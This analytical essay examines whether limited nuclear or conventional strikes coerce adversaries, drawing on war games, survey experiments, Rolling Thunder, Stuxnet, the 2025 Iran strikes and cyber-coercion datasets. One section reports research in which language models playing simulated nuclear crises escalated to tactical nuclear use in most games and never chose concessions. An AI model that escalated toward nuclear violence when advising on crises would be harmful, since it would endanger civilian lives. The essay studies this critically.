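Two former officials gave evidence to the Joint Committee in 1976, after the revised casualty figures had become public. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, said he could well imagine Soviet leaders starting with military targets and leaving the cities alone if they thought war was unavoidable. He believed they would make every effort to stop a war from escalating, because they regarded war as a tool of policy. William Foster, a former director of the American arms control agency, expected "tremendous pressures for escalation" after even a few explosions.

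Better fallout estimates could not have settled their disagreement. An American president who had lost 5.6 million citizens would have had a reason to stop, with about 210 million left to protect. The president would also have faced a public demanding revenge. Ball listed such pressures, but he had no more evidence than Nitze or Foster about which would prevail. Carter wrote that "there are no experts on nuclear war", and Drell and von Hippel ended their article by quoting Kissinger's 1965 remark that nobody knew how governments or people would react to a nuclear explosion when both sides had vast arsenals.

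## What war games and experiments found

No government has fought a limited nuclear war, so officials who wanted better evidence than opinion had to run war games. They gave officers and civilians an invented crisis and recorded what they ordered and why. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe such games as a way to study human judgement where hardly any real-world data exist. They care at least as much about how players reached a decision as about the decision, particularly when a game is played only once or twice.

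Players can become deeply absorbed. Schelling recalled that they came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real" (quoted in Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*). A game can therefore show how a group of officials argues over an ambiguous attack, which options they ignore and who gets overruled. But no player risks losing a real city, radars fail only if the umpires decide they should, and an American playing a Soviet general can only guess what the general would do. The umpires also decide what each attack achieves, so a game cannot test whether their assumptions about bombing are right.

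### Proud Prophet

The Pentagon held its best-known nuclear game, Proud Prophet, at the National War College in Washington in 1983. According to the blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, the secretary of defence used a red telephone every day to discuss ideas with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Schelling, a leading theorist of limited strikes, helped to test them by proposing the scenarios.

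Lawyers, Guns & Money's *nuclear war games* (2024) describes games in which players used tactical weapons in a supposedly limited war, attacked the enemy's leadership, and launched first, in some versions with NATO's nuclear forces and in others without them. In one exchange, the players deliberately spared the continental United States and the European part of Russia, but casualties had already exceeded those of the Second World War while the fighting was still mostly "tactical". Neither side would surrender, and some of the players had become genuinely angry.

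For a time, both sides spared the homelands, which was the kind of escalation boundary Schlesinger had called for in his guidance. This limited where the weapons fell but did not keep casualties low, and each side suffered so much that stopping would have looked like defeat.

The political scientist Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, gave the most influential account of what followed in *The Second Nuclear Age*. In his account, the Soviet team saw the limited strikes as an attack on their country and its honour, and launched an enormous salvo against the United States. The American team responded with a similar salvo, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

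Declassified records only partly support this account. The Defence Department has released its report on the game but blacked out much of it, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. War Room describes the declassified information as sufficient to discuss the game's aims, play and results, but its account relies mainly on Bracken's book, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game, and a New York Times article by William Langewiesche. The book and the interview are insiders' recollections. Insiders are good witnesses to what happened, but outsiders cannot check their explanation of why the Soviet team escalated, which is the most important claim.

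Americans played the Soviet leaders in Proud Prophet, so even a complete record would not show how real Soviet leaders would have acted. The game is reasonable evidence that intelligent people who knew the theory could still lose control of a limited exchange, but it does not show how often they would. It is also weak evidence of whether leaders would use nuclear weapons in the first place, because the players were there to try out nuclear schemes.

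### Bombing by instalments in the Sigma games

Nineteen years earlier, the Pentagon had used a war game to test a non-nuclear form of limited retaliation. American officials were considering whether gradually heavier attacks could persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency ran the game, Sigma I-64, from 6 to 9 April 1964. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) lists three teams of about 15 players each, drawn from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. The teams made two moves, and the umpires judged the results without fixed rules.

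The pressure did not work. The game's director thought that North Vietnam "could absorb any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids, and still keep up its own pressure on the South. War on the Rocks, which quotes him, also reports the conclusion that the strategy would need strong backing from Congress and the public. The director's remark was about South Vietnam's modest forces, so it does not cover everything American bombers could do. But the doubts persisted in later games, and in 1966 the American team and the umpires were still arguing about when or how bombing might bring North Vietnam to negotiate.

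Participants in the Sigma series included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Joint Chiefs chairman Earle Wheeler and Air Force general Curtis LeMay. A Hoover Institution panel on the games credits the games with predicting that the bombing would fail and that the United States would end up in a long, costly war with severe political effects at home. The panel's organisers found little evidence that these predictions influenced policy.

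Sigma deserves more weight than most two-move games because events later tested its forecast, and the actual bombing of North Vietnam failed to compel Hanoi. The game also showed a problem that isn't specific to nuclear weapons. An attacker can signal clearly and control its forces perfectly, yet still fail because the victim cares more about the dispute than about anything the attacker is willing to destroy.

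The main weakness of these games is the umpires' freedom to decide outcomes according to their own beliefs. If they believed that North Vietnam would endure the bombing, it did so in the game. The players could dispute that judgement, as the American team did in 1966, but nothing in the game could show who was right.

### Why American players held back

American officials were often reluctant to use nuclear weapons in war games that left the choice to them. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) examined declassified records of Cold War games that included possible nuclear war. Players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared nuclear retaliation. They also worried about their reputations and thought conventional weapons would sometimes work better.

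Only the first of these reasons depends on the enemy having nuclear weapons. An official who thinks conventional bombs would be more effective has little reason to order a nuclear strike against anyone, even a small one. This gives less reason to fear that having small nuclear options would tempt presidents to use them, at least when other weapons could achieve the same military result. It also suggests that a president who did use one would send a costly signal, because he or she would have had to overcome several kinds of reluctance.

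Pauly's evidence is stronger because many of the players were senior officials of the kind who advise presidents. But their colleagues were watching, and appearing reckless about nuclear war might have hurt their careers. A real president would also care about reputation, but under very different pressures. The records are better evidence of American hesitation to use the first nuclear weapon than of how any government would behave after one had been used.

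### Do cyberattacks provoke less retaliation?

In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented Americans with scenarios in which attacks had comparable effects but used different means, including cyber, conventional and nuclear weapons. Respondents were considerably less willing to retaliate with force after the cyberattack. The means of attack seemed to work as a firebreak, a line that people hesitate to cross even when the damage on either side is similar.

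According to slides from the Hoover Institution (2020), the United States needs to manage such thresholds so that its own minor cyberattacks do not cause escalation and its opponents are afraid to attempt major ones.

Other experiments also found restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that in games about a cyber crisis, players taking Beijing's part preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. The researchers then surveyed 800 people recruited through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred offensive action that would escalate the crisis. These figures do not show how much of the restraint was due to cyber weapons and how much to a general preference for caution.

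In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das varied the consequences of a cyberattack and how firmly the government could attribute it. Support for airstrikes was much higher when the attack killed Americans than when it caused economic harm. When both political parties agreed on who was responsible, support for retaliation rose less, but it rose for a wider range of measures. A saboteur who wants to avoid a violent response therefore has good reason to avoid killing anyone. Being hard to identify may also help, but it weakens sabotage as a threat, because the victim has to know who is making the demand.

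All of these experiments asked members of the public about hypothetical attacks. Respondents could choose restraint without having to defend that choice to an angry legislature. Leaders also have secret intelligence and military plans that a survey cannot reproduce. The results are most useful for comparing reactions to different attacks, and are a poor guide to the actual chance of war.

### Cyber threats to nuclear command

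Schneider and two colleagues ran the largest of these games, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally powerful neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising, took over a disputed region and threatened to use any means to protect it. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces, and players learned it was considering using them first. The teams had about three hours to plan their responses to both crises.

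The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear attacks, though nobody knew for how long. The second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third group was in both positions and the fourth in neither. The researchers deliberately made the weapon more effective than any real one was likely to be, reasoning that if it did not change the players' behaviour, weaker weapons probably would not either.

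| Group | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear use, first crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon only | 41% | 0% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 0% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, about ten teams at most, so the differences between the groups depend on a handful of decisions. In these games, vulnerable teams that lacked a cyber weapon of their own became more careful, partly because they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. Ball and many other writers on nuclear command had feared the opposite, that leaders who expected to lose control of their weapons might use them early.

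The cyber weapon itself caused more trouble. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of the teams that had only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the vulnerability. More than 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still wrote a cyberattack on nuclear command into their plans. Of 43 teams that described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined a cyberattack with other military strikes, and only four planned military strikes without a cyberattack. Players had read almost the same cautious language about the weapon and the vulnerability, but they trusted the weapon and played down the vulnerability.

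Many players thought the cyberattack was less escalatory because it was covert, but some also wanted it to send a message. One team wrote, "Try to keep undercover, but our goal is to show we can defend ourselves." The team did not explain how the neighbour would receive the message if the attack stayed secret.

Other teams tried to protect their arsenals by automating nuclear launch or letting lower-ranking commanders fire. One planned to authorise those commanders to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the neighbour about this policy. If that team had faced one that considered a cyberattack a discreet alternative to bombing, the cyberattack could have triggered nuclear retaliation.

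Schneider and colleagues gave the teams no live opponent. This let them compare 115 teams under the same conditions, but no team faced the consequences of its plan. A vulnerable team knew that its command system could be attacked, but never had to decide what to do during an attack. The games are therefore better evidence about the temptation to launch a cyberattack than about how its victim would respond.

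### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have recently replaced human players with large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Those models are now obsolete, and the scenarios could not show how reputations develop over a long crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne built a more elaborate game. He is a strategist at King's College London, not the Keith Payne who wrote in praise of Schlesinger. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

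On every turn, both models assessed the crisis and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At the nuclear levels, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. Only that model received information about the accident.

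Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. His count includes every move at or above the level of a tactical strike, and two of the higher levels are threats against cities, so the rate of actual use may be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2. One of those moves was a final warning before a strategic strike, and the other was a set of tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini was the opponent both times and could not tell that the all-out attack was an accident.

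Limited strikes seldom persuaded an opponent to back down. In Payne's appendix, opponents de-escalated after 4 of 28 moves at or above the tactical level, or 14 per cent, though his main text gives 18 per cent. If the 28 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 6 and 32 per cent. The uncertainty is wider than that because several cases came from the same games and only three models played. Showing that nuclear attacks made opponents more stubborn would also require knowing how often the models de-escalated after conventional attacks.

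The scoring strongly discouraged backing down. On each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and it gained more if the gap was wider, so a model that answered a nuclear strike with restraint would usually lose territory. Threats against cities also counted for much less until one side had made a tactical nuclear strike or gone further, which gave models a reason to cross the nuclear threshold. These rules make the game a poor test of Kahn's prediction of a quick ceasefire, because the side that was behind had little to gain from one.

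The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even in games where it had been losing for many turns.

Deadlines had a particularly strong effect on GPT-5.2, which reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Compellence needs a deadline, as Schelling argued, but GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a deadline may also convince a losing player that it has nothing left to protect. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so he cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure.

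Panda and Reddie object to treating such contests as war games. They argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models but very little about human leaders. They suspect that the models escalate partly because their training texts say much more about threats and resolve than about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

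Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The same model became far more violent in other scenarios, so its training alone cannot explain the result. Payne's games show at least that a model's restraint in one crisis is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which would matter if governments relied on such models for advice.

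### Why the results differ

Human teams used nuclear weapons in 9 per cent of the second crises that Schneider and her colleagues staged, while Payne's models reached the tactical level in 95 per cent of their games. The gap looks like a difference between people and machines, but some of it may come from the number of decisions. A human team submitted one plan for each crisis. Payne's games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns on average, which gave the two sides 22 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each decision carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

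1 − 0.91²² = 0.87

This is only an illustration, because real decisions depend on earlier ones and the two sets of crises were different. Still, it shows why a low rate of nuclear use in a short game should not reassure anyone about a long crisis. It is also relevant to limited retaliation, which requires leaders to make the same dangerous decision repeatedly.

Studies with human players found fairly consistently that people are reluctant to use nuclear weapons first. Pauly found this among Cold War officials, and Schneider and colleagues found it in a much more varied group. One of their players wrote of being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use the arsenal. Less evidence exists on whether a small attack persuades its victim to stop, but most of it suggests that it does not. North Vietnam held out in Sigma, the Soviet team escalated in Proud Prophet, and the models mostly did not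 back down. These adversaries were played by umpires, Americans and computer programs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They may all have drawn on the same American ideas about how a determined enemy behaves.

Choosing better players would solve only part of the problem. More than half of the 580 players in the cyber games were senior professionals, but only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise and 71 per cent were American. Cold War games had fewer but more powerful players. It is also unclear which way low stakes distort the results. Players who cannot die may be more willing to gamble, but real leaders may be both more frightened and more vengeful. The anger in Proud Prophet suggests that even imaginary losses can make people want to retaliate.

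Above all, the research lacks a good test from the victim's side. The political scientists Sukin and Seitz have designed a survey experiment that comes closer. They describe hypothetical attacks on the United States to American adults, varying whether the weapons are nuclear or conventional and whether they hit a military base, a nuclear facility or a civilian site. They ask whether the country should concede or retaliate, and record the respondents' emotions and reasons. The experiment can measure how much pressure for revenge a president might face after a small nuclear strike, but not whether the president would give in to it.

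## What past campaigns of graduated force and sabotage achieved

Leaders have had to decide whether to give in to limited attacks, though the attackers used conventional weapons or computer code rather than nuclear weapons. The United States gradually escalated its bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. Around 2009 the computer worm Stuxnet damaged machinery at an Iranian nuclear plant, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Useful points of comparison are what the attacker demanded, what it held back, how the target understood the attack and what the target did next. Another is whether any effect came from persuasion or from physical delay, because an attack that only slows a project can look for a while as if it has changed the target's mind.

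### Rolling Thunder

President Lyndon Johnson began the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign in March 1965 to make North Vietnam stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. According to the air power historian Mark Clodfelter (2015), Johnson planned to increase the bombing slowly so that he could watch how China, the Soviet Union and the American public reacted. The raids would move steadily north until they threatened the factories of Hanoi and Haiphong. The planners assumed that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, prized this small industrial base and would abandon the Viet Cong to save it.

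This campaign was limited retaliation with conventional bombs, using the threat to the factories as leverage. Schelling's influence on the plan is disputed. Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, notes that Schelling advised John McNaughton, the Pentagon official who helped shape the campaign, but the extent of his involvement remains unclear. Schelling later denied that his theories had directly influenced American policy.

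Johnson also paused the bombing to give Hanoi a chance to respond. In May 1965 he stopped it for five days, and American diplomats in Moscow tried to pass a message to the North Vietnamese embassy, which returned it. Hanoi denounced the pause as a trick. A 37-day pause that began on Christmas Eve did not lead to talks either. Hanoi insisted that the United States stop bombing unconditionally before the two governments could negotiate, so it would not offer concessions in return for a pause.

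During these years North Vietnam adapted by moving people out of the towns, scattering its fuel stores and obtaining air defences from the Soviet Union. The flow of men and supplies to the South grew. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon found that the bombing had not measurably reduced Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South, so the campaign was failing to impede North Vietnam as well as to persuade it. In *Air Power and Limited War*, a dissertation on the three American air campaigns against North Vietnam, Clodfelter likewise judged that Rolling Thunder had achieved little politically.

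Hanoi finally agreed to talk in April 1968, days after Johnson stopped bombing most of North Vietnam. It did not stop supporting the war in return, and the Tet Offensive that winter had shaken Johnson at least as much as the bombing had shaken Hanoi. A defender of the strategy could still argue that it had always offered relief from the bombing as a reward.

### Was the bombing too gradual?

The political scientist Robert Pape gave the best-known explanation of the failure in *Bombing to Win* (1996), which compared three ways of coercing an enemy from the air: punishing civilians, raising the risk of future damage by steps, and showing the enemy that its military strategy will not work. Pape called the third method denial, by which he meant persuading the enemy that it cannot win, so that it gives up.

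North Vietnam was a poor target for all three. Its economy was mostly agricultural, so bombers had little industry to threaten. The guerrilla war in the South needed few supplies from outside, so cutting the roads did not stop it. Hanoi also cared far more about unifying Vietnam than about its factories. In terms of the earlier worked example, Hanoi would have lost more by yielding than from the damage Johnson was threatening, so there was no bargain for the bombing to enforce. Schelling reportedly said later that the Viet Cong "weren't rational", but it is not irrational for a movement to refuse to give up victory to save a few power stations if it values victory more.

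Many American air commanders blamed the slow start, arguing that gradual attacks gave Hanoi time to disperse its supplies and build its defences, and that a heavy blow in 1965 would have shocked its leaders into negotiating. Pape replied that there was "no evidence" that such a blow would have done better in 1965 than in 1967. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website that quotes him, adds that by the end of the war the Americans had bombed virtually every target worth bombing.

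Pape's reply does not fully answer the objection. North Vietnam had spent two years preparing by 1967, so the heavier raids of that year were not a fair test of a surprise attack in 1965. But a surprise attack would have faced the same farming economy and the same guerrillas, and it would have destroyed early on the factories that were supposed to serve as hostages. The strategy was bad to begin with, and gradualism probably made it somewhat worse.

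The American bombing of 1972 is the usual counterexample, because Hanoi signed a peace agreement the following January. *The Limits of Air Power*, Clodfelter's book on these campaigns, explains why the later bombing worked better. Nixon wanted less than Johnson had, and better relations with Moscow and Beijing left him freer to use force. North Vietnam had also become more vulnerable by launching a conventional offensive, whose tanks and artillery needed fuel and ammunition. The agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, so Hanoi conceded much less than Johnson had demanded. Because the severity of the bombing, North Vietnam's vulnerability and the size of the American demand all changed at once, nobody can separate their effects from this case alone.

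Johnson held back because he wanted to avoid a war with China, protect his domestic programme and keep allies on his side. Hanoi could see which targets he avoided and could reasonably conclude that he was afraid to attack them. The threat to bomb them was therefore weaker than the planners had intended.

Graduated force sometimes succeeds. NATO's bombing of the Bosnian Serbs in 1995 preceded a peace settlement, although Croatian and Bosnian armies were also defeating the Bosnian Serbs on the ground. Echevarria warns against settling on a single cause in such cases. He thinks it is still unclear why Rolling Thunder failed or what finally made the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic accept NATO's demands in 1999.

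Pape thought that stepwise risk strategies were even weaker than punishment in conventional disputes but could work in nuclear ones, where the threatened damage has no practical limit. Rolling Thunder is therefore weak evidence against a limited nuclear strike. It is better evidence about coercion in which the attacker's next step would also be conventional, because the target can estimate the worst that is likely to happen and decide to endure it.

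### Stuxnet

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at very high speed. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant fail while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Fewer than half of the installed machines had been enriching uranium at the time, so Iran could absorb the loss more easily than if all of them had been in use.

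David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other experts told him this was too high, because enrichment had recovered quickly. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2013, found the evidence of serious damage circumstantial and thought that discovering the worm might even have helped Iran by showing it where it was vulnerable. The officials had a reason to make their operation sound successful, and their estimate depended on how much progress Iran would have made without the worm, which nobody could observe.

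Stuxnet was hardly an attempt at coercion. The UN Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, but nobody connected the broken centrifuges with that demand. According to Sanger, the United States and Israel ran the operation, and its planners wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. Engineers who think a machine broke by itself cannot comply with a saboteur's wishes, because they do not know the damage was deliberate.

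Like coercion, secret sabotage can influence a target's choices, but it does so by deceiving the target about a project's prospects rather than by threatening it. If a project keeps failing for no visible reason, its leaders may lose faith in it and spend the money elsewhere. This effect depends on the sabotage staying secret, and security researchers exposed Stuxnet in the summer of 2010. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that malicious software had caused problems with some centrifuges.

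Iran could then guess who was responsible, so uncertainty about the attacker was no longer the main obstacle to sending a message. But neither government claimed the attack, said what Iran could do to prevent another, or promised to stop if Iran complied. Iranian leaders learned that their enemies could attack inside Natanz, but had to decide for themselves what the attack meant.

Iran kept building centrifuges after Stuxnet and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013. It had also begun enriching some uranium to 20 per cent in February 2010. Iranian hackers attacked American banks and were widely blamed for disabling thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi oil company, in 2012. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. At most, Stuxnet may have delayed the nuclear programme long enough for sanctions and diplomacy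 to work, which would be a real achievement.

The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Talks on restoring the agreement had just begun, so Iran may have wanted the extra leverage anyway. Even so, the sabotage gave Iran an occasion to take a step the saboteurs presumably wanted to prevent.

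### The June 2025 attacks on Iran

In early 2025 President Donald Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a new nuclear agreement. The deadline passed in June without one, and on 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian military commanders, scientists and nuclear sites. American aircraft joined the attack on the night of 21 June, Washington time. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said they had dropped 14 bunker-buster bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Cruise missiles hit a third site, at Isfahan.

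Trump (2025), in *Announcement of Targeted Air Strikes by U.S. Military on Key Nuclear Facilities*, combined denial with coercion. He said the strikes had aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and had done so completely. He also said that Iran "must now make peace" and that "there are many targets left", most of which American forces could destroy in minutes. Unlike the makers of Stuxnet, he claimed responsibility for the attack, made a demand and described what he could still strike.

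Trump's demand for "peace" was vague. It could mean a ceasefire, which Iran could accept in a day, or the end of its nuclear programme, which it had refused to give up for two decades. He wanted peace to come "quickly" but set no date. The strike also weakened his bargaining position in one respect, because he had just announced the destruction of what Iran most wanted to protect. He could now threaten mainly other things, such as its armed forces, economy and leaders.

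Some powerful Iranians did want to bargain. Parry, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition*, cite reports that former president Hassan Rouhani had urged senior clerics to press for concessions, including a suspension of enrichment. Others, including Ali Larijani, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, reportedly tried and failed to reach Khamenei to argue for new talks. Parry and colleagues could not establish what part any of these men played in the ceasefire. If the reports were accurate, the attacks had begun to change some minds, but the people they persuaded could not get through to Khamenei, who had the final say.

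### Iran's reply at Al Udeid

On 23 June Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the large American air base in Qatar. It had warned Qatar beforehand, and Qatar had told the United States. The Americans had already moved aircraft away and evacuated the base. Air defences shot down 13 missiles and let the other go because it was heading somewhere harmless. Nobody was hurt.

Iranian officials explained the attack almost as soon as it was over. They said that the number of missiles matched the number of American bombs and that the base was outside populated areas (Rising, Gambrell and Lidman, 2025, *Iran launches limited retaliation to U.S. attack on nuclear sites*). The numbers matched only if one counted the bunker-busters and ignored the cruise missiles. Iran had chosen a number that both governments would recognise, which is what an escalation boundary requires. The New Arab's *Iran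 fires missiles at US base in Qatar* quotes the Iranian security council as saying that the attack posed no threat to "our friendly and brotherly country, Qatar". Qatar nevertheless called it a flagrant violation of its sovereignty.

Iran's leaders were also addressing their own public. State television played martial music and called the attack a mighty response, and the security council's statement, as quoted by Rudaw, even claimed that Iran had destroyed the base. Washington had received a warning in time to move its people. Trump could have embarrassed Iran's leaders by retaliating, but he said it was time for peace, and about five hours after the attack he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.

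Iran's 2025 attack on Al Udeid is the clearest recent example of a government keeping its retaliation small and its opponent interpreting it correctly. Parry and colleagues compared it with Iran's attack on American bases in Iraq in January 2020, after the United States had killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iran gave warning both times, but the 2020 attack injured at least 64 American servicemen. In 2025 Trump had said that he would respond if Iran harmed Americans, so Iran knew roughly what would provoke him and stayed well short of it.

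Iran was asking for something easy, however, since it wanted only to deter another American attack, which Trump already seemed unwilling to order. The small salvo may also have reflected weakness, because Israel had destroyed many of Iran's missile launchers. And Iran sacrificed so little in the attack that it showed little resolve. A nuclear attacker could not easily copy Iran's advance warning, since several hours' notice of a nuclear strike would let the enemy disperse its forces or fire them first.

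### What the attacks delayed and what followed

American officials disagreed within days about how much damage the bombing had done. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked preliminary assessment that it had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild the main facilities, and in July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months.

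These estimates conflict less than they seem to. A country can restart a few hundred centrifuges long before it has rebuilt its enrichment industry, and it may not need that industry if it already has enough highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Iran had told Grossi on 13 June that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and it may have moved some before the American strikes.

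The attacks had a lasting physical effect. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's previously known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. But Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the war. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

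The bombing therefore reduced Iran's capabilities, but it also limited what outsiders could learn about them, and a delay is less useful to an attacker who cannot tell when it has ended. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access in November 2026.

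The ceasefire lasted eight months. In February 2026, Trump said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme. On 28 February, during a new round of talks, the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale. They killed Khamenei and other senior officials. Larijani, who had reportedly wanted to negotiate in 2025, also died in the war. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were among the targets. Iran struck American bases and allies across the region and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but the fighting resumed in July.

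Iran and the United States could each claim that the other had broken the bargain of June 2025. Iran had stopped shooting, which was one meaning of "peace", and the United States attacked it anyway. In Washington's view, Iran had never complied, because it had neither given up enrichment nor readmitted the inspectors. A precise demand in 2025 might not have produced agreement, but it would have shown each side whether the other had complied.

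In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president against its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about its programme. Inspectors' reports could help an attacker choose targets, so a government that expects more bombing has a real reason to keep inspectors out, though Iran may simply have been looking for an excuse. The threat of further force was supposed to make compliance attractive, but it made one form of compliance, admitting inspectors, more dangerous.

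### Counting concessions to cyberattacks

Single cases are easy to dispute, so researchers have also tried to count outcomes across many cases. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled a dataset of cyber operations between rival states and recorded whether the target made an observable concession afterwards. The Modern War Institute at West Point published the team's account of the second version, which covers 2000 to 2020. Newsome (2018) quotes an earlier figure in a review of the team's book, *Cyber Strategy*. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

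| Source of the figure | Operations or episodes | Share followed by a concession | Approximate number of concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 book | 192 | 5.7% | 11 |
| Dataset, version 1.5 | 266 | 4.5% | 12 |
| Dataset, version 2.0 | 433 | 2.8% | 12 |

The researchers observe that concessions have become rarer as the data have expanded, but the absolute number hardly changed. On these figures, the second version of the dataset added 167 incidents and no net concessions. The falling percentage could mean that cyber coercion was getting less effective, or that the researchers were finding more operations that had never been meant to coerce anyone.

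Newsome stresses that most attackers in the data were stealing secrets or spreading false information, and a spy who wants to remain undetected does not hope for a concession. Espionage makes up 61 per cent of the incidents in the second version of the data. If all 12 concessions followed the other incidents, the rate among those would be about 7 per cent. Degradation, or damage to the target's systems, is the category closest to sabotage and accounts for 10.7 per cent of incidents, or about 46. Even if all the concessions followed these, the rate would be only 26 per cent, and the true figure is probably lower.

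That is still much better than 2.8 per cent. The IT Law Wiki's *Cyber Compellence* summarises a 2017 paper by the same three authors, which found that disruption and espionage did not visibly change the target's behaviour in the near term. The rare concessions usually followed American operations, often ones aimed at degradation. The United States can back up a cyberattack with sanctions and the world's strongest armed forces, so the target may have been yielding to those. The paper describes cyber operations as an addition to other instruments of power.

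Deciding what counts as a concession also takes judgement. In 2014 hackers damaged Sony Pictures' network and demanded that it withhold *The Interview*, a comedy about killing the North Korean leader. Cinemas refused to show the film and Sony cancelled the release, then offered it for download. The book counts this as a failure because North Korea did not get the outcome it wanted. Newsome objects that the cinemas and Sony gave way, at least at first, and that other studios became more cautious. Recoding the case as a success would raise the book's success rate only from 5.7 to 6.3 per cent, but with about a dozen successes in total, a few similar recodings could change the rate considerably.

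The researchers rely on public sources, so they miss some concessions. A government that quietly drops a project after a cyberattack has every reason to deny that the attack influenced it. The dataset also includes few incidents that reach five or six on its ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass death, and none that go higher. It therefore shows what modest cyberattacks have achieved, but provides almost no evidence about an attack that destroyed something a government considered vital.

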